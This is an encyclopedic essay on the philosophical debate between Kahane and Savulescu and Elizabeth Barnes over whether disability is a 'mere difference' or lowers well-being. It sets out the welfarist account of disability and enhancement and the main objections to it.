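# Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu on disability and "mere difference"

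## The dispute, and Elizabeth Barnes's case that disability is a mere difference

*Disability and Mere Difference* is a short paper in moral philosophy by Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, published in the journal *Ethics* in April 2016 (volume 126, number 3, pages 774–788). It answers the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's article *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability*, which appeared in the same journal in 2014 (volume 125, number 1, pages 88–113). The two papers concern whether a disability such as blindness or paralysis by itself makes a person's life go worse, or only makes that person different from most others. Barnes defends the second view. Kahane and Savulescu reject it, and their paper criticises her defence of it against an old and popular objection about the wrongness of causing disability.

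The dispute builds on two older explanations of disability. On the medical model, a disabled person's limitations come from the condition of their body or mind, which suggests treatment as the remedy. On the social model, they come from the way other people have arranged things, such as stairs without ramps, public meetings without interpreters, and employers who will not hire disabled people. In 1976 a British campaigning group, the Union of the Physically Impaired against Segregation, published an influential statement of the social model, writing that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". The group used "impairment" for the bodily condition and "disability" for the exclusion that society adds to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability*, few people defend the medical model openly, but doctors and philosophers often take parts of it for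 granted. The entry also reports critics' complaint that the stronger social models leave out the effects of impairments themselves. Barnes looked for a position between the two models. She conceded in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009) that some of the suffering in chronic pain would outlast any improvement in social attitudes.

Both models are about where the disadvantages come from, whereas Barnes and her critics disagree about well-being, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers also disagree about what well-being consists in. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and little pain. Desire theorists hold that it depends on whether people get what they want. On objective-list theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, and Griffin (1998), in *'Wellbeing', 'welfare', 'utility' and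 'quality of life'*, gives happiness, knowledge, accomplishment and personal relations as typical examples. The choice of theory matters for disability because a hedonist would judge a blind woman's well-being by her experiences, whereas an objective-list theorist might count sight itself as a good, in which case she lacks something however cheerful she is.

### What the view claims, and what it concedes

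On the mere-difference view, disability makes a person different but does not by itself make that person worse off. On the bad-difference view, disability does by itself make a person worse off, even in a fully accommodating society. The clause about the accommodating society comes from a passage in Barnes's 2014 paper that Wallis (2019) quotes in *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one's child?* A fully accommodating society is arranged so that disabled people face no avoidable disadvantage. That takes more than an end to prejudice, because a town whose residents bear no ill will towards wheelchair users may still have steps at every door.

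Because the test concerns an imagined society, Barnes can accept that disabled people today have lower well-being on average. In Barnes (2016), *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, she lists poverty, unemployment, isolation and poor access to education among the things that now accompany disability, and complains that the philosophers John Harris and Peter Singer had attributed to her side the absurd claim that disability does no harm at all. She can also accept that a disability may deprive someone of a real good, such as hearing music. She does not say that every harm of disability is social in origin. This separates her from the strong social model, on which the disadvantages would disappear once society changed.

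She denies that any of these concessions shows that disability as such makes people worse off. In *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?*, Crawley (2022) observes that no defender of the bad-difference view has set it out as fully as Barnes set out hers, and that two matters need settling first, which he calls instrumentality and probability. The first is roughly whether disability is bad in itself or through its effects, and the second is whether it always lowers well-being or only makes lower well-being likely. The answers matter a great deal to Kahane and Savulescu, whose own claim is about what disabilities are likely to do.

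In *The Minority Body* (2016), which develops the view at length, Barnes also restricts her claim to physical disability, and Lim uses "disability" in that sense throughout *Review of Elizabeth Barnes' The Minority Body*. Dementia and severe depression are therefore not counterexamples, since the argument doesn't cover intellectual or psychiatric disabilities. Barnes avoids defining physical disability by harm. On her definition, a person is disabled if they have a bodily condition for which the disability rights movement seeks justice, judged by the movement's own rules about solidarity. This leaves open whether the condition is bad for the person who has it, as it must if the mere-difference view is not to be true merely by definition.

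### Local harm and overall harm

The argument for the view depends on a distinction that Barnes introduced in 2009. As she reconstructs the usual reasoning, disability makes life harder, so it has a negative impact on quality of life, so it makes people worse off. She thinks the problem is in the second step, because "quality of life" can mean either how things go in one area or at one time, or how a person's life goes on the whole. In the book she defines something as *locally bad* for a person if it lowers their well-being with respect to some particular feature or time, and *globally bad* if it lowers their overall well-being.

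The usual reasoning fails whether its middle step is about local or overall quality of life. If the step is about local quality of life, Barnes accepts it, but the conclusion does not follow, since a trait that makes a person's life worse in one area may make it better in another. If the step is about overall quality of life, the conclusion would follow, but the step is unsupported. Barnes also thinks it is false, chiefly because many disabled people report that their disabilities have enriched their lives on balance. The same reasoning applies to objective lists. Even if hearing is a good in its own right, it does not follow that a deaf person is worse off overall, because deafness might bring other goods.

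Barnes supports this view mainly by comparing disability with sex and sexuality. Being gay or female has made life harder for many people, but few would infer that being gay or female in itself makes someone worse off. Some gay people find their sexuality a burden and would change it if they could, while others value it greatly, and we can't tell how well a man's life is going just from knowing that he is gay. Barnes proposes that disability is neutral in the same sense. It can affect how well a person's life goes, but whether for better or worse varies from person to person.

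An obvious reply is that the hardships of being gay come from other people, while those of multiple sclerosis come largely from the disease itself. Barnes answers that both traits bring a mixture. A gay man cannot have a biological child with his partner, which may grieve him in any society, and people tend to underestimate how much of the difficulty of disability comes from the attitudes of others. She concludes that the contrast is one of degree, and slight. That seems too favorable to her view, at least for conditions that involve constant pain or fatigue, where society may be able to remove only a small part of the hardship. But the distinction between local and overall harm does not depend on this comparison. Even a large local harm that comes entirely from the body does not settle how the trait affects a life as a whole. The distinction alone cannot show that the gains usually match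 the losses, and for that Barnes needs evidence about actual lives.

### The causation-based objection

Many philosophers have thought that they could refute the mere-difference view without any such evidence, by looking at what it would permit. One of them is Jeff McMahan, whose *Causing Disabled People to Exist and Causing People to Be Disabled* (2005) is a main source for this line of thought. The causation-based objection comes in two halves. Here is the half about causing disability:

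1. If disability is a mere difference, then it is permissible to cause a nondisabled person to become disabled.
2. It is not permissible to do that.
3. So disability is not a mere difference.

The other half is about removing it:

1. If disability is a mere difference, then it is impermissible to cause a disabled person to become nondisabled.
2. It is permissible to do that, and often admirable.
3. So disability is not a mere difference.

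Both arguments are valid, so Barnes has to reject a premise in each, and she mostly disputes the conditionals with which they begin. An act can be wrong even if the condition it produces is no worse than the one it replaces. The conditionals draw their appeal from the assumption that changing a neutral trait is trivial. On that assumption, if blindness were like red hair, blinding people would be no worse than dyeing their hair. But it is wrong to dye a stranger's hair without asking, and eyesight shapes a life far more than hair colour does. In her 2014 answers, Barnes develops this objection through a series of cases, and her explanation differs from case to case.

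It is plainly wrong to blind an adult friend by playing carelessly with a laser, and Barnes agrees. She gives two explanations that do not rely on blindness being bad. The first is that people should not drastically change another adult's life without consent, even if the change leaves that person no worse off. Changing a friend's sex without consent would be wrong, for example, even though neither sex is worse than the other. The second is transition costs, the pain, loss and readjustment of *becoming* disabled, as distinct from being disabled. A woman who loses her sight at forty has to relearn how to read, cook and cross a road, and she may grieve for years, even if her new life is as good as her old one.

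Transition costs are a solid part of the case because people can accept them whatever their view of disability. Ness and Barclay, who examine these costs in more detail than Barnes does, argue that they can severely lower well-being for a time, and can therefore make it wrong to cause disability even if disability is a mere difference. They add that a person who has built a life around being disabled may also face heavy transition costs in becoming nondisabled.

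Consent also resolves much of the argument about removing disability. On Barnes's view, a disabled adult who wants a cure may have one, because it is valuable for people to decide what their own bodies will be like. Only forcing a cure on an unwilling adult would be objectionable, and a defender of the bad-difference view could agree.

Infants are a harder case for Barnes. A baby cannot consent, and adults routinely make large decisions for babies. A baby also has few habits or plans to lose, so the transition to disability would disrupt its life less. Yet most people think that disabling a baby is at least as bad as disabling an adult. Barnes appeals to non-interference, the principle that one should not make major changes to another person's traits without consent or strong justification. She again compares disability with sexuality. Most people would object to someone altering an infant's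 future sexual orientation, and this objection does not assume that either orientation is worse.

If the principle of non-interference explains why it is wrong to make a sighted baby blind, it also counts against making a blind baby sighted. Barnes accepts this, and says in the book that the two acts do not differ in this respect. She expects most readers to disagree, but replies that intuitions about disability have formed in a society prejudiced against disabled people. To the suggestion that disability exposes a child to greater risks, she responds that such risks depend on circumstances and could disappear in a better society, as could the risks of growing up gay. The principle allows interference with "strong justification", which a treatment that spared a baby constant pain would presumably have. For a condition like deafness, she thinks the case for intervening is much less clear than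 people suppose.

In 2009, Barnes had given a different answer about children. She imagined a parent who refuses a polio vaccine because disability is only a difference, and whose child then catches polio. She said the parent acts wrongly, because parents must protect their children from serious local harms even when later benefits might outweigh them. This earlier answer is closer to common opinion. It also relies on disability being a serious harm of some kind, and it favours preventing disability over causing it, an asymmetry she later gave up for infants.

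Barnes's even-handed treatment of causing and removing disability in infants is unpopular, and it is also the part of her position most open to objection. Begon (2018), reviewing the book, points out that Barnes admits some particular disabilities may be bad for people but draws her conclusion about infants for disability in general. A reader could accept that disability in general is neutral and still think it plainly wrong to give a baby one of the bad disabilities, and right to remove it.

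The last case is conceiving a disabled child. Consent, transition costs and non-interference do not apply here, because the parents have not changed an existing, nondisabled child. If they had chosen otherwise, a different child would have existed. Barnes holds that choosing to conceive a disabled child is sometimes permissible, but wrong when done frivolously. When the choice is frivolous, the fault can lie in the parents' attitude to a weighty decision, and the same fault would be present if they chose some other trait on a whim. Wallis cites a survey in which three per cent of American clinics that test embryos before implantation reported having done so for couples who wanted to select for a disability. She uses Barnes's view to argue that deaf parents may sometimes select for deafness.

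The causation-based objection interests Barnes because it is supposed to offer more than a bare intuition that disability is bad. It is meant to give "independent traction", a reason to reject the mere-difference view that even its defenders would have to take seriously. She thinks it fails to do so. Where everyone agrees that causing disability is wrong, as in the laser case, consent and transition costs explain the wrong equally well on either view. Where the two views differ, as in the infant case, the critic has to explain why making a baby disabled is worse than making a disabled baby nondisabled. The only explanation Barnes can find is that it is worse to be disabled, which is the claim the objection was meant to support.

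## The welfarist account of disability, and how it guides decisions to change human capacities

Kahane and Savulescu define disability in terms of harm, which Barnes does not. They set out their definition several years before their exchange with her, in a 2009 book chapter, *The Welfarist Account of Disability*, and a shorter article, *Disability: A Welfarist Approach* (2011). The article defines a disability as any stable physical or psychological property that significantly reduces a person's well-being in given circumstances, excluding any reduction caused by prejudice against that person. They propose this as a change to the word's meaning and accept that it will sometimes conflict with ordinary usage. They think the ordinary concept obscures what matters in deciding whether to treat a condition, select against it or leave it alone.

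### The definition, clause by clause

The property must belong to the person's own body or mind, which rules out being unemployed or living far from a hospital, and it must be stable, which rules out a hangover. It need not be abnormal, which is the main break with the medical model. Whether a trait is abnormal depends on what other people are like, and Savulescu and Kahane don't see why that should matter to how well one person's life goes. A starving man is no better off because many others are starving too. Similarly, they argue that it makes no difference to a very short man's well-being whether his height results from a genetic abnormality or from ordinary variation. They also doubt that achondroplasia, the most common cause of dwarfism, lowers a person's quality of life much apart from the effects of prejudice, so they consider it a mild disability at most.

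Because the definition refers to well-being, it makes disability bad for the person who has it. Barnes thinks that a definition should not settle this in advance. Savulescu and Kahane reply that in ordinary speech it already makes no sense to say that one knows something is a disability and then ask whether it is bad. Barnes would surely call that a sensible question, but Savulescu and Kahane's other reply is better. On their definition, one can find out whether deafness is a disability only by deciding what well-being is and then discovering what raises and lowers it, not by consulting a dictionary or a table of normal functions. They are inclined to think that most familiar disabilities will qualify, but allow that some may not.

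The wording of this clause varies. In the 2009 chapter, a disability "tends to" reduce well-being, compared with a realistic alternative. In the body of the 2011 article it leads to a significant reduction, while in the abstract it makes a worse life more likely. Crawley's question about probability applies here. If a blind woman's life has gone very well, her blindness may still be a disability in the sense of making a worse life more likely, but perhaps not if a disability must actually have lowered her well-being. The word "significant" is also hard to reconcile with Kahane and Savulescu's examples, since they count short sight as a disability while calling it very mild.

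Circumstances matter because the same trait can help in one setting and harm in another. A tendency to rest and store spare calories as fat is an advantage where food is scarce, but a serious disadvantage where food is plentiful and people move little. A trait's effect also varies from person to person. Most people would be worse off without a leg, but a few people with body integrity identity disorder want a healthy limb removed. Some of them remain deeply distressed after long counselling and psychiatric treatment. Savulescu and Kahane suggest that for such a person, having the limb might be the disability and amputation the remedy, particularly if a good prosthesis is available. They insist only that a gut reaction to the surgery is not evidence, and they call their suggestion a hypothesis that would need evidence about how such patients fare.

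The last clause excludes the effects of prejudice, but not every harm with a social cause. Many social arrangements suit hearing people better than deaf people, and Kahane and Savulescu deny that all such arrangements must be unjust. Barnes's test assumes full accommodation, whereas theirs sets aside only the effects of prejudice and leaves obstacles such as stairs in place. A man who uses a wheelchair could therefore have a disability on their account even if paralysis is a mere difference on hers.

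Calling his condition a disability also does not imply that doctors should treat it. The lost well-being is bad in itself, and the trait is bad only because it causes that loss. Replacing the stairs with ramps might do as much good as restoring his legs. The choice between them depends on cost, safety, ease and justice, and there may be overall reasons to do neither.

Once disability is no longer defined by departure from what is normal, everyone has some disabilities. Savulescu and Kahane mention asthma and dyslexia, and they suggest that poor impulse control may be a far greater disability than a missing arm. In support, they cite a 1990 study in which Shoda, Mischel and Peake related preschool children's ability to wait for a reward to their abilities as adolescents. The study did not compare impulsive people with people who had lost a limb, so the ranking is a conjecture. It does explain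 why Savulescu and Kahane want such a wide category, since people notice a missing arm but may overlook traits that do more damage.

### Enhancement and the selection of children

The welfarist account defines enhancement by the same test in reverse. As Zohny, Earp and Savulescu recount in *Enhancing Gender* (2022), Savulescu, Kahane and Anders Sandberg defined an enhancement in 2011 as any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises their chances of leading a good life in the relevant circumstances. They wanted to avoid the usual line between treatment, which restores normal functioning, and enhancement, which goes beyond it. A standard puzzle about that line concerns two equally short boys, one with a hormonal disorder and one with short parents. Growth hormone would be treatment for the first and enhancement for the second, although other children may bully both equally. On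 the welfarist definition, it is an enhancement for either boy if it is likely to make his life go better, and medical treatments in general are one kind of enhancement.

It follows that increasing a capacity does not always enhance a person, and that reducing one sometimes does. In *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* (2014), Earp, Sandberg and colleagues develop this point for the brain sciences, where researchers had mostly discussed boosting capacities such as memory and attention. In a more disturbing case, doctors in 2004 gave Ashley, a girl from Seattle with a severe brain impairment, high doses of oestrogen to stunt her growth and removed her uterus and breast buds. Her parents said that this would improve her quality of life, partly because a smaller girl is easier to include in family activities. The treatment took her further from the human norm, which on the medical model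 makes her more disabled. Savulescu and Kahane conclude that it enhanced her if the claims about its effects on her well-being were correct.

Decisions about an unborn child are often choices between possible children. In *The Moral Obligation to Create Children with the Best Chance of the Best Life* (2009), Savulescu and Kahane defend the principle of procreative beneficence. According to this principle, a couple who are going to have a child and can choose among several possible children have a significant moral reason to pick the one whose genes offer the best prospect of well-being. The principle implies that parents have a reason to avoid disability in the welfarist sense, which by definition lowers well-being, but it does not favor normal children as such.

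Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, a deaf couple, had a son in 2001 with sperm from a friend whose family had been deaf for five generations. They wanted a deaf child, though they said that a hearing child would also be a blessing, and they regarded deafness as an identity rather than a disability. Savulescu and Kahane accept that deafness might be only a trivial disability for someone who lives entirely within a well-resourced deaf community. They say that hearing could even count as a kind of disability for a deaf adult whose projects are closely tied to being deaf and who would find gaining hearing painful. But a newborn has no such projects, and nobody can be sure that he will spend his life in a deaf community. Savulescu and Kahane think that deafness usually lowers well-being in the world as it is, so by their principle the couple had a significant reason to choose differently,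 though other reasons might outweigh it.

Prejudice complicates the use of the principle. The definition of disability excludes the effects of prejudice, but the principle concerns expected well-being, which prejudice can lower. A couple choosing between embryos might therefore have a reason to avoid dwarfism because of how other people would treat the child, even if dwarfism were not a disability. The definition of enhancement raises the same difficulty, because what counts as an enhancement can depend on whether the "relevant" circumstances include other people's prejudices.

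### Whether the account covers too much

Many critics find the category unusable. In *Disability as Inability* (2020), the philosopher Gregory objects that it excludes disabilities that may do no harm on balance, such as deafness or a few missing toes, and includes traits that aren't disabilities but may do a good deal of harm, such as a grumpy temperament. Requiring the trait to be stable doesn't help, since grumpiness can last a lifetime and paralysis caused by a virus might wear off. Gregory also finds it odd that we would have to study how happy paraplegic people are to learn whether paraplegia is a disability. He prefers a theory on which being disabled means being less able than is typical to do something, partly because of atypical features of one's body and not because of other people's attitudes to those features.

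Begon objects on policy grounds that governments and campaigns need the word "disabled" to pick out people who are being treated unjustly, which it can't do if it applies to everyone. Begon would reserve it for people whose impairments, together with their surroundings, deprive them of opportunities to which justice entitles them. Koon (2022) takes this further in *The Medical Model, With a Human Face*, arguing that if deaf people who flourish are not disabled, and lazy or short-tempered people are, then public money should apparently move from sign-language interpreters to escalators for lazy people.

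The point about interpreters is weaker than it looks, because disability on this account depends on circumstances, and having an interpreter is one of the circumstances in which those deaf people flourish. If the state withdrew the interpreter, their deafness might well lower their well-being, so the account gives the state a reason to keep paying for one. Koon's better argument concerns two men who would benefit equally from help, one disabled in the ordinary sense and the other merely impulsive. Koon expects almost everyone to think that the disabled man should come first. A welfarist could explain that priority by appealing to justice or desert, but could not derive it from the welfarist definition of disability.

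Gregory's account also has a problem with breadth, since he accepts that being unable to roll one's tongue may strictly be a disability, though one too trivial to mention. Savulescu and Kahane can say much the same about short sight, because on their account disability comes in degrees and a larger loss of well-being gives a stronger reason to act. This seems a fair answer when deciding whether to change a particular trait. A doctor considering an operation needs to know how much it would help, and gains little from learning whether the patient counts as disabled. But the answer doesn't work for discrimination law, which has to specify whom it protects. Savulescu and Kahane partly concede this when they say that replacing the existing concept in medicine and law would take an unlikely revolution, and that they have the more modest aim of clarifying hard ethical cases.

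### Whether it gives a verdict without a theory of well-being

Even in those hard cases, no one can apply the account without saying what well-being is, and Kahane and Savulescu decline to choose among hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. They argue that the choice matters less than it seems. Hedonists and desire theorists value friendship and achievement because people enjoy them and want them. Objective-list theorists usually accept that pleasure is good and pain bad, and that well-informed people tend to want what is good for them. So the theories differ much less about what makes a life go well than about why it does. Hardly anyone denies that chronic pain makes a life worse, and parents, schools and governments rely on such judgements every day.

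Zohny (2018), a defender of the account, imagines a case in *Moral enhancement and the good life* that is a good test of this reply. A drug called Altruix promises to improve a person's moral motives and behaviour, and a woman takes it because she wants to be morally better. At first she becomes kinder and more generous, people respond warmly, and her new sense of purpose far outweighs the effort. On all three theories, the drug has enhanced her, because she enjoys her life more, is getting what she wanted, and has closer relationships.

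As she keeps taking the drug, she donates more and more of her income, sells most of her furniture and donates the money, loses touch with her friends and family, and gives a kidney to a stranger. She is exhausted and in pain, and cries herself to sleep over the suffering of others. Zohny concludes that the drug has now disabled her, and a hedonist would readily agree. A desire theorist has to ask which desires count. She has given up far more than she would have agreed to, given the desires she had before taking the drug. But her life might be going rather well by her current desires, because the drug has made helping strangers what she wants most, and she does it all day. An objective-list theorist would weigh her lost friendships against what she has accomplished, and would also need to decide whether moral goodness is itself good for the person who has it, which philosophers dispute.

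Now suppose the manufacturer adds an ingredient that keeps her cheerful while she does all this. If she is now happier than she was at the start, the hedonist must reverse the verdict and call the drug an enhancement. On an objective list theory, she has gained some pleasure but has still lost her friends. The theories agree as long as a person's feelings, the satisfaction of her desires and her other goods all improve or all worsen. They disagree when a change alters what she wants or makes her content with less.

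That is awkward for Savulescu and Kahane, because people who adapt to a disability may do both. In a note to the 2011 article, they consider the finding that many disabled people report about as much well-being as anyone else. They reply that, even if the reports are accurate, we would need a purely hedonic conception of well-being to conclude from them that disability does no significant harm. This may be right, but it means that the theories disagree about the most disputed cases, so Savulescu and Kahane can't rely on agreement there.

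Hirsch (2025), in *Well-being and enhancement*, raises the same difficulty for the welfarist definition of enhancement. The definition was meant to give the debate a clear and shared understanding of the term and to help people agree on whether to enhance human capacities, and she thinks it does neither. She argues that people who are not welfarists will not share a definition that makes enhancement good for the person enhanced, especially if they have in mind changes meant to serve the common good that leave the individual somewhat worse off. She also criticizes the welfarist account for equating a good life with one high in well-being, since someone who sacrifices their own interests for others may lead a good life that is not good for them.

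Hirsch's main complaint is that the authors tried to avoid vague words such as "health" and "normal" but replaced them with another, "well-being". If well-being depends even partly on a person's own attitudes, nobody can say whether a procedure is an enhancement without asking the person who would undergo it. A doctor would oddly have to tell a patient that an operation counts as medical treatment only if it also improves the patient's subjective well-being. The account does seem to supply some reasons, for instance to fund most therapies before most other interventions, but Hirsch argues that these come from an unstated theory of well-being. She suspects that the authors hold an objective theory that allows for differences between people.

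Hirsch wants to keep the account. Health systems with limited money have to decide which new procedures to offer, and she thinks debates about enhancement have concentrated on autonomy and neglected whether a procedure does people any good. To make well-being usable in such decisions, she borrows the bioethicist Dan Brock's distinction between primary and agent-specific functions. Primary functions, such as having healthy organs, moving about and communicating, are valuable in almost any life. Agent-specific functions matter because of a particular person's plans. A device that gave a musician absolute hearing might do more for her than treating her limited ability to walk, so in a single case an agent-specific function can come first. For general policy, Hirsch would ask how fundamental a good is and how substantially it improves lives. This usually favours treating disease, so she would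 keep some distinction between treatment and enhancement. For example, arthritis in a pianist's fingers spoils her everyday life as well as her playing, whereas she can play superbly without absolute hearing.

This proposal would make the account much easier to apply, but harder to defend against Barnes. Brock's primary functions include ambulation. If the list counts walking as a basic component of well-being, then paralysis lowers well-being in at least one respect, whatever the evidence about how paralysed people live. Barnes could accept that as a local harm, but she would want to know why losing an item on the list should lower well-being overall.

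Levin (2023), in *A World of Difference*, disputes Savulescu and Kahane's claim to share important commitments with disability advocacy, citing their treatment of reproduction. She argues that once powerful biotechnologies exist, procreative beneficence would oblige all parents to maximise the same few capacities in their children, including intelligence, self-control and a cheerful disposition. Parents' choices would become highly standardised, and people's own values, aspirations and experiences would carry no weight. She thinks this wrongs everyone, and disabled people most of all.

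The charge is less convincing against the definition of disability, which allows that deafness may suit one adult and not another. It has more force against the principle, because a child who does not yet exist has no values to consult, so parents must rely on generalisations about which traits make lives go well. But the principle does not require parents to ignore what disabled people report about their own lives. When deaf parents say from experience that deaf lives go well, they offer evidence about well-being, which Savulescu and Kahane must weigh because they deny that anyone can answer such questions by reflection alone.

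## Whether disability lowers well-being apart from prejudice

Disabilities in the welfarist sense lower well-being by definition, so Kahane and Savulescu's disagreement with Barnes is about the conditions people ordinarily call disabilities, such as deafness and paralysis. In the 2016 paper they claim that most of these are likely to lower well-being considerably in the world as it is, even apart from the effects of prejudice. They call this the "detrimental difference" view, a label they prefer to "bad difference", though Barnes replied that the two sounded the same to her.

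Kahane and Savulescu's claim is weaker than the claim that disability is bad in itself. A shortage of money isn't bad in itself, but it usually makes life worse by stopping people from doing worthwhile things. Kahane and Savulescu think disability is bad in roughly this way. Because their claim is about what is likely, it allows for exceptions, such as a deaf man who escapes conscription into a dangerous war. It also concerns the actual world with the prejudice removed, whereas the bad-difference view concerns a fully accommodating society.

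### The argument from options

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Lacking a basic capacity, such as hearing, removes valuable options.
2. Having fewer valuable options tends to make a person's life go worse.
3. Much of this loss of options does not come from prejudice or injustice.
4. So lacking a basic capacity tends to make a person's life go worse, even apart from prejudice and injustice.

A deaf person can't listen to classical music, and a change in other people's attitudes wouldn't alter that. Deafness might open up other options, such as life in a signing community. But Kahane and Savulescu see an asymmetry, since a hearing person can learn sign language and could even have her hearing removed.

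Barnes calls this reasoning simplistic and says that it ignores a large literature on Deaf gain, the sensory, communicative and social experiences that are distinctive of Deaf people (the capital letter marks membership of a signing community). Cooper (2007), in *Can it be a good thing to be deaf?*, discusses some of the gains and losses. People deaf from birth may become more sensitive to vibrations and to what they see. They miss birdsong and symphonies, but a brain can take in only so much, and hearing may not be an advantage in a noisy flat. Cooper also stresses that people born deaf learn to deal with the world in a radically different way. If so, a hearing adult who learned to sign, or destroyed her own hearing, would not acquire this way of dealing with the world.

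Crawley, in *Disability, Options and Well-Being*, sides with Kahane and Savulescu about the asymmetry. Defenders of the mere-difference view sometimes list being able to work peacefully in a noisy place among the benefits of deafness, but he sees no important difference between this and a hearing person's using noise-cancelling headphones. That seems right about peace and quiet, but headphones don't provide other benefits of deafness, such as a childhood among other Deaf people. As Crawley recognises, whether deafness reduces the number of a person's options depends partly on how finely we divide them. Still, it would be surprising if the gains and losses were equal for every disability, and Barnes's case doesn't depend on that.

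Barnes's other answer is that a person can have fewer options without being worse off. She has limited mobility, and she says that she would be at a disadvantage in running and lifting in any society. But she denies that such disadvantages are systematically connected with overall well-being. She doesn't think that a separate advantage has to make up for them, and she doesn't regard them as an injustice. Ebenezer Scrooge has far more opportunities than his clerk Bob Cratchit, yet nobody assumes that Scrooge's life goes better. We also don't assume that the swimmer Michael Phelps has higher well-being than the rest of us because he has more physical ability.

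Scrooge is a poor counterexample to a claim about tendencies. His life goes badly because of his character, and Cratchit would surely be better off with some of Scrooge's money. Phelps is a better example. Most people lose little by swimming more slowly than an Olympic champion, presumably because they have plenty of other good things to do, and perhaps disabled people do too. Several defenders of the mere-difference view similarly argue that people can get the basic goods of life in many ways, so a blind woman can get enough beauty from Mozart and a paraplegic man can get enough play from wheelchair basketball.

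Crawley gives three reasons to think that extra routes still help:

- **Taste.** A blind woman may enjoy her job, but she might have enjoyed being a surgeon more, and we can't assume that the options she lacks would have suited her less well than the ones she has.
- **Occasion.** A novel is no substitute for a conversation on an evening when one wants company.
- **Combination.** A deaf man who relies on signing and lip-reading can't chat while he watches a film. A mother whose chronic fatigue sets in by mid-afternoon can't cook for her children after school, although cooking and seeing her children are both open to her at other times.

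Crawley also thinks this defence undercuts Deaf gain. If extra options add nothing once a person has enough, then the special options that come with disability add nothing for most disabled people either. Barnes offers her two answers as alternatives, so she can avoid the problem by relying on only one. But she can't easily say both that deafness benefits people by giving them new options and that people who already have enough options gain nothing from more.

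Crawley has shown that losing options is probably a disadvantage. He does not claim to have shown that disability lowers well-being overall, and he expects each additional option to matter less the more options a person has. He thinks the remaining disadvantage is still significant, but he bases this on examples rather than measurement. Kahane and Savulescu need more than this, because they say that disability is likely to lower well-being *considerably*.

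### Which society to compare with

How much well-being disability costs apart from prejudice also depends on what we put in prejudice's place. Suppose that we could measure a woman's well-being on a single scale, with and without the paralysis that makes her use a wheelchair. These figures are invented:

| Circumstances | Well-being |
|---|---|
| Without the disability | 100 |
| With the disability, today | 80 |
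| With the disability, prejudice removed | 90 |
| With the disability, full accommodation | 98 |

Kahane and Savulescu would compare 90 with 100 and find a considerable loss. Under Barnes's 2014 definition, we should compare 98 with 100, and she would point out that the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 2. If every wheelchair user ended up two points down, the bad-difference view would still be true by a small margin. But Barnes would expect some people to end up at 95 and others at 105. Both sides could accept every figure in the table and still describe paralysis differently.

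Other writers use baselines in between. Andrić and Wündisch (2015), in *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?*, imagine a society that treats disabled people as it ought to, so they need a theory of justice to say whether the woman would be at 91 or 97. Crawley imagines a society without stigma or unjust policies, in which public places and media are as accessible as budgets and technology allow. He still counts the harm that remains because resources are limited, because the debate began when disabled people claimed that they would do as well as others if there were no prejudice, and they did not say the same about scarcity.

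Kahane and Savulescu attribute to Barnes a principle they call INJUSTICE. According to this principle, if a society has the means to remove the overall disadvantage of disability and does not do so, the disadvantage must be due to prejudice and injustice, and so the mere-difference view is correct. Anyone who accepted it could count the eight points between 90 and 98 as injustice whenever society could have supplied them, and set them aside along with the prejudice. But the principle is implausible, because a town might be able to rebuild every old house for wheelchair users only by closing its hospital, and keeping the hospital open would not be unjust.

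Barnes says that she does not endorse INJUSTICE, is not even sure what it means, and thinks it has little to do with her view. Someone who thought disability a terrible misfortune might, for that very reason, think that justice requires society to remove its disadvantages wherever it can. Barnes seems right about this, and her definition doesn't need the principle, because it is stated in terms of a fully accommodating society.

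The detrimental difference view and the mere-difference view can therefore both be true, since the first concerns the woman at 90 and the second concerns her at 98. So some of the disagreement is about which comparison matters. A patient deciding whether to have an operation next month has little use for the figure of 98. But the figure of 90 will mislead someone who wants to know whether the woman's troubles come from her body or her surroundings, because changing her surroundings would remove most of the ten-point shortfall.

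Lim, in *Reviewing Resistances to Reconceptualising Disability*, argues that people's convictions about disability and well-being already reflect such facts about surroundings. He claims that our conviction that a trait lowers well-being grows stronger the more costly we judge it to accommodate, or the more accommodating it would require us to change our institutions and values. Accommodating psychopaths, for example, might cost little but would require giving up the expectation of reciprocity on which many institutions rest. Accommodations can also conflict. Railings that guide blind people along a pavement can keep wheelchair users off it, and signals loud enough for people who are hard of hearing may be unbearable for some autistic people.

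Lim then imagines a society with infinite resources and very advanced technology, which could accommodate any trait without burdening anyone. He says the conviction that disability lowers well-being would be groundless there, and people who insisted on it might well be prejudiced. He acknowledges that this holds only for constraints that accommodation can remove. Unlimited money would help with stairs or a shortage of interpreters, but it is hard to see how rearranging society would stop a joint from hurting. A cure might, but it would change disabled people's bodies, which Lim distinguishes from changing the world.

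Barnes (2020), in *Replies to Commentaries*, compares the difficulties of disability that accommodation can't remove with those of pregnancy. Paid maternity leave makes working life fairer for women, but it can't remove the exhaustion and pain of pregnancy, and we don't conclude that women are worse off overall than men. Likewise, she thinks disabled people's lives can be as good as other people's even though some of these difficulties would remain in a more just society. She admits that the analogy is incomplete, since the difficulties of disability usually last longer and often affect more of a person's life.

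### What disabled people say about their lives

To show that disabled lives often are as good as nondisabled ones, Barnes relies on what disabled people say about them. Her argument for trusting them is inductive. People have often wrongly dismissed what marginalized groups said about their own experience and well-being, as they did with gay people in the 1950s and transgender people in the 1980s, and these mistakes seriously harmed people who were already vulnerable. Barnes concludes that when the disability rights movement says disability is not suboptimal, we should need very good reasons to decide that it is systematically mistaken. She doesn't claim that activists are infallible, and she doesn't rely only on the point that nondisabled people may be biased.

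She adds that nondisabled people are very bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are with their lives, and cites George Loewenstein and David Schkade's 1999 review of research on how people predict feelings. This matters to the argument from options. Kahane and Savulescu can know that deaf people can't hear music without guessing how deaf people feel, but their argument also requires them to judge how much a life loses by going without music. Hearing people seem likely to get that kind of judgement wrong.

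Outsiders' guesses about disabled people's well-being don't match disabled people's own reports, but this doesn't show how the same people would have fared without their disabilities, which is what the two sides disagree about. Cooper makes this point about deafness, noting that nobody has been born both deaf and hearing, so nobody can compare the two from experience. Some deaf people try cochlear implants and give them up because they prefer being deaf, but their brains had already adapted to deafness when they tried hearing. Others are delighted with their implants, but people who seek an operation are more likely to have been unhappy beforehand. Testimony is still better evidence than a hearing person's imagination, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that deaf people are generally wrong about their own lives.

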